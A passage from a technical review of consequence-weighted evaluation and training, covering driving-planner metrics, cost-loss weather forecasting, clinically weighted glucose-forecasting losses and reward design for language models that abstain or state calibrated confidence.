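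*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight driving systems to test whether scores from recorded scenes predict how well a planner drives when its own choices affect what happens next. A score that multiplied ratings for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving performance in simulation. With only eight systems, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. Earlier work had found no reliable link between driving performance and older scores based on the distance between the planned path and a human driver's path.

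*iPad* (2025) compared saved versions of one planner from different points in training. The overall score rose with driving performance, but versions with better collision scores tended to drive worse. The paper suggests this happened because the other vehicles in the recorded scenes couldn't react to the car. A severe penalty for collisions could therefore make the ranking worse if the test misjudges which plans lead to collisions.

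*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) provides the closest evidence that a planner can identify important errors. Its method tests how the planner would react to imaginary objects and uses the results to decide where the detector should look. On 155 simulated routes, this led to fewer needless hard stops than any other detection method tested. It also missed the fewest situations that required braking, although that advantage was statistically significant against only two of the other methods. The experiment measures braking rather than safety, as the paper states.

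*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) grades errors without a planner, by how hard the car would have to work to avoid a collision. A car traveling at 15 m/s has to brake at 5.6 m/s², an emergency stop, to stop within 20 meters, but at only 1.1 m/s² to stop within 100 meters. Failing to detect a stationary car is therefore much worse at the shorter distance. This method avoids the planner's faults but relies on assumptions about how the vehicles will move, though these are easier to inspect.

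### Weather: weights taken from the user's costs

Meteorologists often value forecasts with the cost-loss model. A user can pay $C$ for protection against an event that would otherwise cost $L$. If the event has a probability of $p$, going without protection costs $pL$ on average, so the user should pay for protection when

$$pL > C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

This is the same decision threshold as for the glucose alarm. Needless protection costs $c_{FP} = C$, and a missed event costs $c_{FN} = L - C$ more than protection would have, so $c_{FP}/(c_{FP}+c_{FN}) = C/L$.

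Suppose two fruit growers each lose \$20,000 if frost strikes an unprotected crop. One can protect the crop for \$1,000 a night and the other must pay \$10,000. Frost comes on 10 nights out of 100. A cautious forecaster warns of frost on 27 nights and catches 9 of the 10 frosts, while a selective one warns on 9 nights and catches 6. The table shows what each grower would pay over the 100 nights.

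| Basis for decisions | Grower with cheap protection ($C/L$ = 0.05) | Grower with expensive protection ($C/L$ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious forecaster | \$47,000 | \$290,000 |
| Selective forecaster | \$89,000 | \$170,000 |
| Best fixed rule | \$100,000 (always protect) | \$200,000 (never protect) |
| Perfect forecast | \$10,000 | \$100,000 |

The first grower should use the cautious forecaster and the second should use the selective one. The second grower would do better with no forecast than with the cautious forecaster. The ranking reverses at $C/L = 1/6$, where the two forecasters' costs are equal. The selective forecaster is more accurate, at 93 percent against 81 percent, so choosing by accuracy would give the first grower the wrong forecaster.

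To compare users, meteorologists convert these costs into relative economic value:

$$V = \frac{E_{\text{fixed}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{fixed}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

Each $E$ is the average expense under that way of deciding. A perfect forecast has a value of 100 percent, and one only as good as the best fixed rule has a value of 0. The cautious forecaster's value is 59 percent for the first grower and −90 percent for the second. A chart of $V$ against $C/L$ serves much the same purpose as a decision curve.

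If a forecaster gives probabilities instead of warnings, both growers can use the same forecast and apply their own thresholds. Forecasters can get these probabilities from an ensemble, which is a set of runs of a weather model with small variations. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which forecasts heavy rain up to six hours ahead, uses the share of runs that exceed a given rain rate as the probability of exceeding it.

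*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares an AI ensemble with a single forecast at weather stations. The value of each depends on the user's ratio of protection cost to preventable loss ($C/L$). For unusually high temperatures a day ahead, the single forecast has positive value for users with ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble for those between 0.01 and 0.71. From the seventh day, the ensemble's value shifts toward users with low ratios, while the single forecast keeps a small value for users with ratios above about 0.3. A user whose protection is cheap relative to the loss should therefore choose the ensemble, but one whose protection is expensive may prefer the single forecast.

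Very low ratios are difficult even for probability forecasts. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) finds that AI models struggle to provide value for several kinds of event when $C/L$ is below 0.01. One possible reason is that an ensemble of 50 runs can't give a probability between 0 and 2 percent, so someone who should act at 0.5 percent can't tell whether the risk is 0.1 or 1 percent.

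Few evaluations of AI weather models measure the operational consequences of errors. According to *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), they usually report one or two scores, often RMSE, which rewards models for smoothing out their forecasts. Published estimates of a forecast's value to users can also be too high. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) reports the value at the best threshold for each ratio, and cautions that this is the most a user could gain and that a user who sets the threshold in advance may gain less.

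### Which weights can be checked against outcomes

The costs in the cost-loss model are the easiest to check. A grower knows what protection costs and can use last winter's records to calculate what each forecaster's warnings would have cost. The loss from an unprotected frost is harder to estimate, because a grower who protects the crop every time never observes that loss. Protection may also prevent only part of the loss. If it prevents half, the threshold for protecting doubles to $2C/L$.

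*Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) shows how much such uncertainty can matter. It estimates what AI weather forecasts are worth to electric utilities, which can send repair crews out before a storm. Under the study's central assumptions, sending crews early is worthwhile if it costs less than \$1,546 per county per day. The limit rises tenfold, to \$15,457, if each megawatt-hour of lost power costs \$5,000 and sending crews early speeds up repairs by 50 percent. A utility can check the repair speedup against its own records, but it has to estimate what an outage costs its customers.

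Developers can check weights from a planner by running the same detectors in simulation to see whether a worse PKL goes with more collisions. None of the driving studies above did this for PKL. The result would depend on the simulator. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, for example, the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does.

MQM's weights are harder to check because they aren't tied to any particular use. No single outcome could show that a major error is five times as bad as a minor one for contracts, novels and weather reports alike. Even evaluators who define an error's severity by its effect on the audience rarely measure that effect. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, Ding (2026) had experts score interpreters and translation software on whether the message would reach a listener, but did not test whether real listeners understood it.

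An evaluator can test the weights by measuring how much errors harm one specific use of the translations. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied machine-translated exams for language models. One French translation turned "wrong" in the moral sense into "false", and a model that had answered the English question correctly missed the French one. Across the exams, translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points, although removing their estimated effect hardly changed the models' ranking. The same method could show whether major errors lower accuracy five times as much as minor ones.

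The surveys behind the glucose grids also rely on judgment, but they concern a specific use. A clinician who rates the risk of leaving low blood glucose untreated is making a claim about what happens to patients, so evidence could show the rating is wrong. That evidence is scarce, whereas a weather forecaster can compare warnings with the weather every day.

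## Training numerical predictors with unequal error costs

An evaluator can score a finished forecaster by averaging the zone penalties of an error grid, but a developer can't easily train a forecaster on those penalties. Most training programs use gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each of the model's internal numbers changed slightly, then moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This works only if the loss changes when the forecast does.

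Suppose the true glucose is 60 mg/dL and every forecast in zone D of the Clarke grid has a penalty of 10. All forecasts from 73 to 179 are in that zone, so lowering one from 120 to 110 doesn't change the penalty. The gradient is zero, so it doesn't show that a lower forecast would be better. The penalty drops from 10 to 0 at 72, where the forecast enters zone A, but small changes to a forecast of 120 don't reach that value.

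### Squared error with a smooth penalty

The usual repair is to keep squared error, which falls steadily as a forecast approaches the true value, and multiply it by a penalty that rises gradually in the dangerous parts of the grid. Del Favero, Facchinetti and Cobelli (2012), in *A Glucose-Specific Metric to Assess Predictors and Identify Models*, introduced this as the glucose-specific mean squared error, or gMSE. It penalizes overestimates of lows and underestimates of highs. With the parameter values listed by Contreras, Oviedo and colleagues (2017), in *Personalized blood glucose prediction*, the loss for one forecast is

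$$\text{pen}(y,\hat{y})\,(y-\hat{y})^2$$

$$\text{pen}(y,\hat{y}) = 1 + 1.5\; s\!\left(\frac{85-y}{30}\right) s\!\left(\frac{\hat{y}-y}{10}\right) + s\!\left(\frac{y-155}{100}\right) s\!\left(\frac{y-\hat{y}}{20}\right)$$

Here $s(u)$ is an S-shaped curve that is 0 when $u$ is 0 or less and 1 when $u$ is 1 or more. The table uses $s(u) = 3u^2 - 2u^3$ in between. The extra penalty for overestimating a low therefore starts at a true value of 85 mg/dL and reaches its full size at 55, provided the forecast is at least 10 too high.

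| True value | Forecast | Squared error | Penalty | gMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 400 | 1.00 | 400 |
| 60 | 80 | 400 | 2.39 | 956 |
| 175 | 150 | 625 | 1.10 | 690 |
| 50 | 75 | 625 | 2.50 | 1,563 |

The first two forecasts are both off by 20, but the loss is 2.4 times as large for the one that misses the low. The last two rows use an example from Contreras and colleagues, who point out that missing a low of 50 is far more dangerous than reading 175 as 150. The loss also no longer jumps at the zone border. When the true value is 60, moving the forecast from 73 to 72 lowers the loss from about 404 to 344.

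The penalty is mild, never exceeding 2.5 for a low or 2 for a high. The forecaster from earlier assigns a probability of 80 percent to 100 mg/dL and 20 percent to 60 mg/dL. Its best report is 92 under squared error and about 85 under gMSE. Someone who eats sugar when the forecast is below 70 would do nothing in either case.

Del Favero and colleagues found that models fitted with gMSE were more accurate at low and high glucose than those fitted with ordinary squared error. De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020) report in *Integration of Clinical Criteria into the Training of Deep Models* that these tests used simple models and simulated patients, and that average accuracy fell. Contreras and colleagues used gMSE to develop forecasting formulas for 100 simulated patients, and 98.3 percent of the two-hour forecasts fell in zones A and B of the Clarke grid. They didn't develop comparison formulas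 with plain squared error, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty helped. Nearly all the remaining forecasts were in zone D, which is the kind of error gMSE is meant to prevent.

### Penalizing wrong trends

A forecaster can be close to the true value at each moment and still jump around so much that its user can't tell whether glucose is rising or falling. De Bois and colleagues therefore added a penalty for errors in the predicted change. Their neural network forecasts glucose both 25 and 30 minutes ahead, and the difference between the two gives a predicted rate of change. The loss, called gcMSE, is

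$$P\,(y-\hat{y})^2 + c\,R\,(\Delta y - \Delta\hat{y})^2$$

where $\Delta y$ and $\Delta\hat{y}$ are the true and predicted rates of change and $c$ sets how much the second term matters. $R$ is 0 if the rate error is in zone A or B of the rate grid and 1 otherwise. $P$ is 10 for a forecast that dangerously overestimates a low, $p_{ab}$ for a forecast in zone A or B, and 1 elsewhere. The loss still jumps at zone borders, but it has a slope inside each zone because the squared error remains.

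The value of $p_{ab}$ controls the trade-off between average accuracy and safety. De Bois and colleagues start with a network trained on ordinary squared error and retrain it with $p_{ab} = 1$. They then cut $p_{ab}$ by 10 percent at a time, retraining from the original network at each step. They stop when the forecasts meet a chosen clinical standard, or when their average error exceeds that of repeating the last reading. No accepted clinical standard exists for glucose forecasts, so the experiment used only the second rule.

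The table shows results for six people with type 1 diabetes. A low counts as an error if the combined value-and-rate grid classifies the forecast as dangerous.

| Training | RMSE (mg/dL) | Lows forecast accurately | Lows forecast erroneously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 20.5 | 38% | 58% |
| Squared error plus unweighted rate errors | 21.5 | 25% | 71% |
| gcMSE, $p_{ab} = 1$ | 21.7 | 54% | 42% |
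| gcMSE, $p_{ab}$ lowered step by step | 23.5 | 61% | 36% |
| gcMSE, $p_{ab} = 0$ | 47.7 | 91% | 8% |

Penalizing rate errors without the grid weights made forecasts of low readings worse, even though it reduced the overall share of erroneous forecasts from 5.1 to 4.1 percent. An average over all readings would have hidden this, because most readings aren't low.

The loss in the last row follows the grid too literally. With $p_{ab} = 0$, it does not reward making a forecast more accurate once the forecast is in zone A or B. The network gets 91 percent of lows right, but its RMSE more than doubles. The stepwise version is a more reasonable compromise, though its average error on the test data was still slightly larger than that of repeating the last reading.

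The choice of model mattered about as much as the loss. De Bois and colleagues trained support vector regression, an older method, without clinical weights, and it forecast 50 percent of lows accurately with an RMSE of 20.2. Results varied widely between patients, so six patients are too few to rank the better versions.

### Weighting by glucose range

A developer can also give more weight to errors in certain ranges of the true value, regardless of the error's direction. Cichosz, Kronborg and colleagues (2021), in *Penalty weighted glucose prediction models could lead to better clinically usage*, multiplied squared errors by 5 when the true glucose was below 100 mg/dL and by 10 when it was below 70. They trained the same kind of neural network with and without these weights, using sensor data from 225 people with type 1 diabetes, and tested both versions on people not included in the training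 data.

| Forecast | Training | RMSE (mg/dL) | MARD | Zone A | Zone C | Zone D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Unweighted | 20.7 | 10.6% | 88.7% | 0.57% | 0.01% |
| 30 minutes | Weighted | 21.6 | 10.3% | 87.2% | 0.28% | 0.01% |
| 60 minutes | Unweighted | 34.6 | 18.6% | 71.1% | 3.38% | 0.16% |
| 60 minutes | Weighted | 37.7 | 17.5% | 69.1% | 1.96% | 0.08% |

The zones are from the Parkes grid. At 30 minutes, weighting halved the unsafe fraction and raised RMSE by about 5 percent. The share in zone A also fell, so a developer who looked only at zone A would have rejected the safer network. MARD improved because it already gives more weight to errors at low glucose. Simple linear extrapolation put 0.37 percent of its 30-minute forecasts in zone C, a smaller share than the unweighted network. Part of the benefit of weighting therefore came from correcting a weakness that the network's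 training had introduced.

The weights apply equally to overestimates and underestimates, but they mainly reduce overestimates of low glucose values. Training with squared error pulls uncertain forecasts toward the average, which is well above 70 mg/dL, so most large errors on low values are overestimates, the dangerous kind. Extra weight on low values lowers these forecasts.

In *Glycemic-Aware and Architecture-Agnostic Training Framework for Blood Glucose Forecasting*, Khamesian, Arefeen and colleagues (2025) use a genetic algorithm to choose the range weights. Their method, GLIMMER, averages the absolute error separately for low, normal and high glucose, then takes a weighted sum of the three averages. The normal range has a weight of 1, and the other two have weights between 1 and 10. The algorithm tries sets of weights, keeps those that lead to the best forecasts, and combines and alters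 them to produce new candidates. For one of the two networks tested, the best weights averaged 3.29 for lows and 2.38 for highs.

A low reading counts for more than these numbers suggest, because GLIMMER averages within each range first, which gives rare readings more weight. For a patient whose readings are 4 percent low, 66 percent normal and 30 percent high, the published formula counts one low reading about 54 times as much as one normal reading.

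The search also doesn't measure harm, because it keeps the weights that give the lowest RMSE on validation data. Khamesian and colleagues acknowledge that RMSE may not reflect clinical usefulness. The best weight for lows ranged from 1.00 to 5.69 among the 12 patients, but this isn't evidence that a low was five times as dangerous for one patient as for another.

GLIMMER's results look better than those of the other methods because both RMSE and safety improved. In hour-ahead forecasts on the OhioT1DM dataset, RMSE fell from 32.0 to 24.0 mg/dL, and the share of forecasts in zone D of the Clarke grid fell from 2.4 to 1.1 percent. Unequal weights alone probably didn't reduce RMSE by a quarter. The full method also adds input features, such as an average over the previous 200 readings, which may explain part of the gain. When Namazi and Shakeri changed only PatchMLP's loss to GLIMMER's, RMSE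 rose in two of three cohorts.

### Building a standard into the loss

Developers can also use an accuracy standard as a training target. Rodriguez-Almeida, Socorro-Marrero and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-based module for interstitial glucose forecasting*, based a loss on the ISO 15197 tolerance. If $\epsilon$ is the error in mg/dL for true values below 100 and in percent above that, the tolerance is 15 and the loss is

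$$\epsilon^2 + 0.1\left(\frac{\epsilon}{14}\right)^{80}$$

The second term is negligible for small errors but rises steeply around an error of 15. It is 0.1 at an error of 14, about 25 at 15, and more than 4,000 at 16, where the squared error is only 256. The term therefore smoothly approximates a pass-or-fail rule.

Training with a consequence-weighted loss made little difference when Rodriguez-Almeida and colleagues built separate glucose-forecasting models for 29 people. The results were similar to those with ordinary squared error, which had slightly better medians. Only one of the three network designs improved clearly, for forecasts an hour ahead, and it still didn't beat the other two. Both versions of the training already gave extra weight to low glucose, which may have left less to gain. A steep penalty also can't make glucose more predictable. If a patient eats an unrecorded meal,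 the forecast may be off by 60 mg/dL whichever loss is used, and the penalty for that one case can outweigh thousands of errors that the model could have reduced.

### What fewer errors on lows are worth

*A clinically weighted loss function for risk-sensitive blood glucose forecasting* (Passant and Corradini, 2026) shows most clearly the trade-off in using a weighted loss. Passant and Corradini trained a transformer, WinFormer, to forecast glucose over two hours, once with ordinary RMSE as the loss and once with each error weighted by glucose range and by its rating on the combined value-and-rate grid.

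| True glucose | Measure | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | RMSE (mg/dL) | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Low | Mean absolute error (mg/dL) | 26.6 | 16.4 |
| Low | Accurate / erroneous | 83.2% / 13.2% | 88.0% / 8.1% |
| Normal | RMSE (mg/dL) | 31.8 | 33.8 |
| Normal | Mean absolute error (mg/dL) | 23.1 | 25.1 |
| Normal | Accurate / erroneous | 92.6% / 2.7% | 92.4% / 2.4% |
| High | RMSE (mg/dL) | 44.9 | 52.3 |
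| High | Mean absolute error (mg/dL) | 30.0 | 34.8 |
| High | Accurate / erroneous | 91.2% / 4.1% | 90.6% / 4.1% |

The weighted loss cut the share of erroneous forecasts for lows by more than a third. Errors grew in the other two ranges, especially for highs, but hardly any more of them counted as dangerous under the grid's rules. Because the grid helped set the training weights, some improvement on the grid is to be expected. The fall in RMSE for lows is evidence that depends less on the grid.

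The net effect of these changes depends on how often the patient's glucose is low. Suppose 4 percent of readings are low, 66 percent normal and 30 percent high. Among 1,000 forecasts, the weighted loss then prevents about two erroneous forecasts of lows and two of normal glucose, but it raises the overall RMSE from about 36.5 to 40.1 mg/dL. By squared error, the weighted model is better only if an error on a low counts for at least 11 times as much as an equally large error elsewhere. For someone who is low 8 percent of the time and normal 62 percent, the break-even weight is about 5.

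A person who sleeps alone and no longer feels the symptoms of low glucose would probably accept that trade. Someone whose treatment rarely causes lows has little to gain from it. The trade may also suit a program that uses the forecast to correct high glucose poorly. If the larger errors on highs are mostly underestimates, as a downward pull would make them, the program would give too little insulin and the patient's glucose would stay high for longer.

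The table groups forecasts by actual glucose, so it doesn't show how many predicted lows were false alarms. Many real lows may also still be missed. If the true value is 60 mg/dL and the forecast is 16 mg/dL too high, the forecast is 76, which is inside the target range.

### Probabilities first, costs afterwards

A developer can instead train the model to state probabilities and leave the costs to the user. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to treat every kind of case separately, both approaches lead to the same action. Training on a weighted loss $\ell$ then produces, for each set of inputs $x$, the output $a$ with the lowest average loss:

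$$a^*(x) = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y,a) \mid x\bigr]$$

Anyone who knows the probabilities of the outcomes for that $x$ can calculate the same $a^*$.

Weighted training leads to the right action only if the loss matches the decision. If a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of 100 mg/dL and a 20 percent chance of 60, the report that minimizes its expected loss under the range weights Cichosz and colleagues chose is about 71, so a user who eats sugar only below 70 does nothing. But if a missed low is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the user should act on a 20 percent chance of a low. Giving squared error a weight of 10 is therefore not the same as treating a missed low as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

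A model can also express uncertainty as a range of values instead of a probability. In *Trustworthy Glucose Forecasting with Physiology-Constrained Neural Dynamics*, Maqsood, Sarwar and colleagues give a range meant to contain the true glucose level 90 percent of the time. They set its width using conformal prediction, which in its simplest form looks at errors on data kept out of training and finds the size that 90 percent of them don't exceed. The system withholds its forecast if the range is too wide or suggests a possible low. In tests, it withheld 5 to 6 percent of forecasts, and the ranges contained the true value 90.5 to 91.5 percent of the time.

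Ranges with such a guarantee can still miss the readings that matter most. If lows are 4 percent of readings, the ranges could miss every one of them and still contain 90 percent of all values. Maqsood and colleagues also train part of their system to reduce the worst errors near low glucose, so their results don't isolate the benefit of applying costs afterwards. Their RMSE of 8.5 to 9.8 mg/dL for forecasts 30 and 60 minutes ahead is so much lower than in most other studies that another group should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result.

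### When weighted training has the advantage

Real models aren't perfectly flexible. A simple model has to make errors somewhere, and the loss determines where.

Suppose a forecaster sorts patients into three equally large groups with risk scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the true chances of a low in these groups are 2, 4 and 30 percent. If the model must fit a straight line through these rates, ordinary least squares predicts −2, 12 and 26 percent. With a decision threshold of 1/11, or about 9 percent, the alarm wrongly sounds for everyone in the middle group, because their predicted risk is above the threshold and their true risk is below it.

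If the developer gives each low ten times the weight, the fitted values become 9, 44 and 78 percent. The matching threshold is now 50 percent, so the alarm correctly sounds only for the third group. With a cost of 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the average cost per patient falls from 0.62 to 0.43. A model that could learn a separate rate for each group would make the right decisions without weighting.

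Ridge regression fits a linear relationship, so it can't follow glucose closely everywhere. This may be why Wolff and colleagues got better forecasts of highs and lows when they trained it with a custom loss.

Weighted training also makes sense when a device can use only one number. An older insulin pump may accept a glucose forecast but not a probability, and its maker may know exactly how it responds to each value. The developer can then train the predictor for that pump, as long as nobody reads the output as a best estimate.

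### How reweighting damages calibration

Weighting by outcome distorts probabilities in a predictable way. If the true probability of a low is $p$ and the developer gives each low $w$ times the weight of other cases, a flexible model will learn to state

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

With $w = 10$, a real risk of 5 percent becomes a stated risk of 34 percent, and a real risk of 20 percent becomes 71 percent. A real risk of 1/11 becomes exactly 50 percent, so a user who acts when the stated risk exceeds 50 percent makes the same decisions as one who acts when the real risk exceeds 1/11. But a parent who acts when the risk exceeds 1/4, and who treats the stated risk as the real one, will respond to an alarm when the real risk is only 5 percent.

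Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested the problem on logistic regression, using simulations and data on ovarian cancer diagnosis. They balanced the training data by removing common cases, repeating rare ones or creating artificial rare ones, which has much the same effect as weighting. The resulting models greatly overestimated the risk of the rare outcome and were no better at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. They detected more of the rare cases at a threshold of 50 percent, but lowering the original model's threshold had the same effect.

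A developer who knows the weight can reverse the formula to recover $p$:

$$p = \frac{q}{q + w(1-q)}$$

This works well only if the model fitted the weighted data closely. It doesn't work at all for a forecast in mg/dL, because a weighted forecast of 71 could mean either a 20 percent chance of 60 and an 80 percent chance of 100, or near certainty that glucose will be 71.

### Training on the decision itself

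Range weights only approximate the quality of the resulting decision, which is what the user cares about. Decision-focused learning trains a model directly on decision quality. The model predicts the cost of each available action, a program picks the action with the lowest predicted cost, and the loss is the regret, which is the chosen action's extra cost compared with the best action.

Regret has the same flaw as a zone penalty. It stays constant until the prediction changes enough to alter the chosen action, then jumps. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, replaced it with a loss called SPO+, which is never smaller than the regret and has a slope wherever the model is wrong about the best action. If $c$ is the list of true costs, $\hat{c}$ the predicted costs, $S$ the set of allowed actions and $w^*(c)$ the best action under the true costs, then

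$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}} = \max_{w \in S}\,(c - 2\hat{c})\cdot w \;+\; 2\hat{c}\cdot w^*(c) \;-\; c\cdot w^*(c)$$

With only two actions, the formula becomes much simpler. Let $d$ be how much more it costs to stay silent than to sound an alarm, and $\hat{d}$ the model's prediction of $d$. Then

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}} = \max\bigl(0,\; |d| - 2\,\text{sign}(d)\,\hat{d}\bigr)$$

Suppose silence actually costs 10 more than an alarm. Predicting this difference as −2 or −1 leads to silence and a regret of 10 in both cases. SPO+ assigns these predictions losses of 14 and 12, so the loss is lower for the one closer to the right decision. The loss reaches zero at a prediction of 5 and stays there for higher predictions. The decision is already right by then, so training does not refine the estimate further.

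SPO+ can lead to the wrong decision when severe errors are rare. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that it leads to the best decisions under conditions that include costs spread symmetrically around their average. The costs for a low-glucose alarm aren't symmetric. If a miss costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 and the chance of a low is 15 percent, $d$ is 10 with a probability of 0.15 and −1 with a probability of 0.85. Its average is 0.65, so the alarm should sound. But the average SPO+ loss is 3.26 for a prediction of 0.65 and only 1.65 for a prediction of −0.5, which would keep the alarm silent. In this two-outcome case, training with SPO+ leads to an alarm only if a low is more likely than not, whatever the costs. Ordinary squared error, applied to $d$, would give the right decision.

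Which of the two approaches works better depends mostly on how well the model fits. In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) proved that, with plenty of data, fitting the probabilities first gives lower regret than training on the decision if the model can represent the true relationship, and higher regret if it can't. In *Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2024) compared 11 methods on seven problems and found that none was best on all of them.

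Decision-focused learning seems well suited to insulin dosing, since the version of PatchMLP trained with GLIMMER's loss chose doses no better than chance in simulation. However, a decision-focused loss requires a value for the harm from every possible dose, including those the patient didn't take. A developer would have to get those values from a simulator or a causal model, and any errors in them would affect the doses the trained model chooses.

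## Training language models with consequence-weighted rewards

A glucose forecaster learns from a loss that compares its prediction with the true value. A language model produces text, so developers often train it with reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each answer. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program (sometimes another language model) scores them. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

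A common scoring rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This encourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues pointed out for benchmarks. The simplest fix is to give +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-L$ for a wrong answer. The model should then answer only if its probability of being right is at least $L/(1+L)$, as in a benchmark with the same penalties. Whether the model learns to do this depends on how the training program compares the answers.

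### When the size of the penalty cancels out

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, standardizes the rewards within the group of answers to one question. If answer $i$ has reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes any constant added to all the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any factor that multiplies them all.

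If a group contains only right and wrong answers, changing $L$ just shifts and stretches the two rewards, so it has no effect. With a share $\rho$ of right answers, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

and $L$ appears in neither. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, derive this result and point out that only groups with all three outcomes preserve the effect of the penalty's size. The table shows two groups of eight answers.

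| Group | $L$ | Right | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 right, 2 wrong | 1 | 0.58 | none | −1.73 |
| 6 right, 2 wrong | 9 | 0.58 | none | −1.73 |
| 4 right, 2 abstentions, 2 wrong | 1 | 0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 4 right, 2 abstentions, 2 wrong | 9 | 0.65 | +0.42 | −1.72 |

In the mixed group, training discourages abstention at $L = 1$ and encourages it at $L = 9$. The switch happens when the number of right answers equals $L$ times the number of wrong ones, here at $L = 2$. This is the usual decision threshold, with the group's answers used to estimate the model's chance of being right. But a model that never abstains can't produce a mixed group. In the training runs of He and colleagues, groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer.

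Some versions of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation. The advantages in the first group are then 0.5 and −1.5 when $L$ is 1, and 2.5 and −7.5 when $L$ is 9. The second pair is five times as large as the first but in the same proportion, so the model learns more from this question without learning to abstain. A developer who keeps the division can get the same effect by multiplying the advantages by a weight for the question, or by using dangerous questions more often in training. Multiplying the rewards by the weight wouldn't work, because the division would cancel it.

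The penalty therefore sets both the threshold for abstaining and how much each question influences training. Without the division, the rewards for right and wrong answers differ by $1+L$. With the costs in UtilityBench, the most dangerous question could influence the model about 99 times as much as the least dangerous one.

Dividing every reward by $1+L$ removes this imbalance and keeps the threshold, but right and wrong answers then differ by 1 on every question. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues use rewards of this kind in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). They show that if the model always attempts an answer, subtracting the group's average reward cancels the penalty, even without dividing by the standard deviation.

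### Rewards for right, wrong and withheld answers

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with GRPO and rewards of +1, 0 and −1. They also tried giving abstentions −0.5 or +0.5, and a two-valued version that scored abstentions like wrong answers, at −1. Because GRPO ignores shifts and rescaling, an abstention reward of $a$ is equivalent to a reward of 0 and a penalty of

$$L = \frac{1+a}{1-a}$$

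for a wrong answer. The experiment therefore tested four sizes of penalty. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult.

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent $L$ | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
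| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

A reward of 0 for abstaining halved the wrong answers compared with the two-valued reward, but it also lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 percentage points. On questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5 percent of the time.

Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 because it gives the highest share of right answers minus wrong ones. But that score weighs the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one equally. If the harm is three times the benefit, the model trained with the equivalent of $L = 3$ is best, at 3.1 points against −1.6 for $L = 1$. The penalty's size had an effect despite the standardization, probably because the model already abstained occasionally before training and so produced some mixed groups.

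In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested a wider range of penalties, using a version of GRPO without the division. For each penalty, they trained a separate small model on puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, about 15 percent of answers were wrong. Penalties from 1 to 5 cut this to below 2 percent, and the models abstained mostly on the harder puzzles.

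The trade-off was steeper on competition mathematics. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent, but the model abstained on 34 percent of problems. With a penalty of 1, it got 87.6 percent right and 6.25 percent wrong. By these figures, the more cautious model is better only if a wrong answer does at least seven times as much harm as a right one does good.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

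A developer can also reward the model for stating how likely its answer is to be right, and let the user decide whether that is good enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and its reward is

$$c - (q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $q = p$, which gives an average reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

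The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it lacks this property. If it replaces the Brier score, an answer with a 20 percent chance of being right, given with an honest confidence of 20 percent, has an average reward of about −0.30. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence has a reward of 0, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up on the question.

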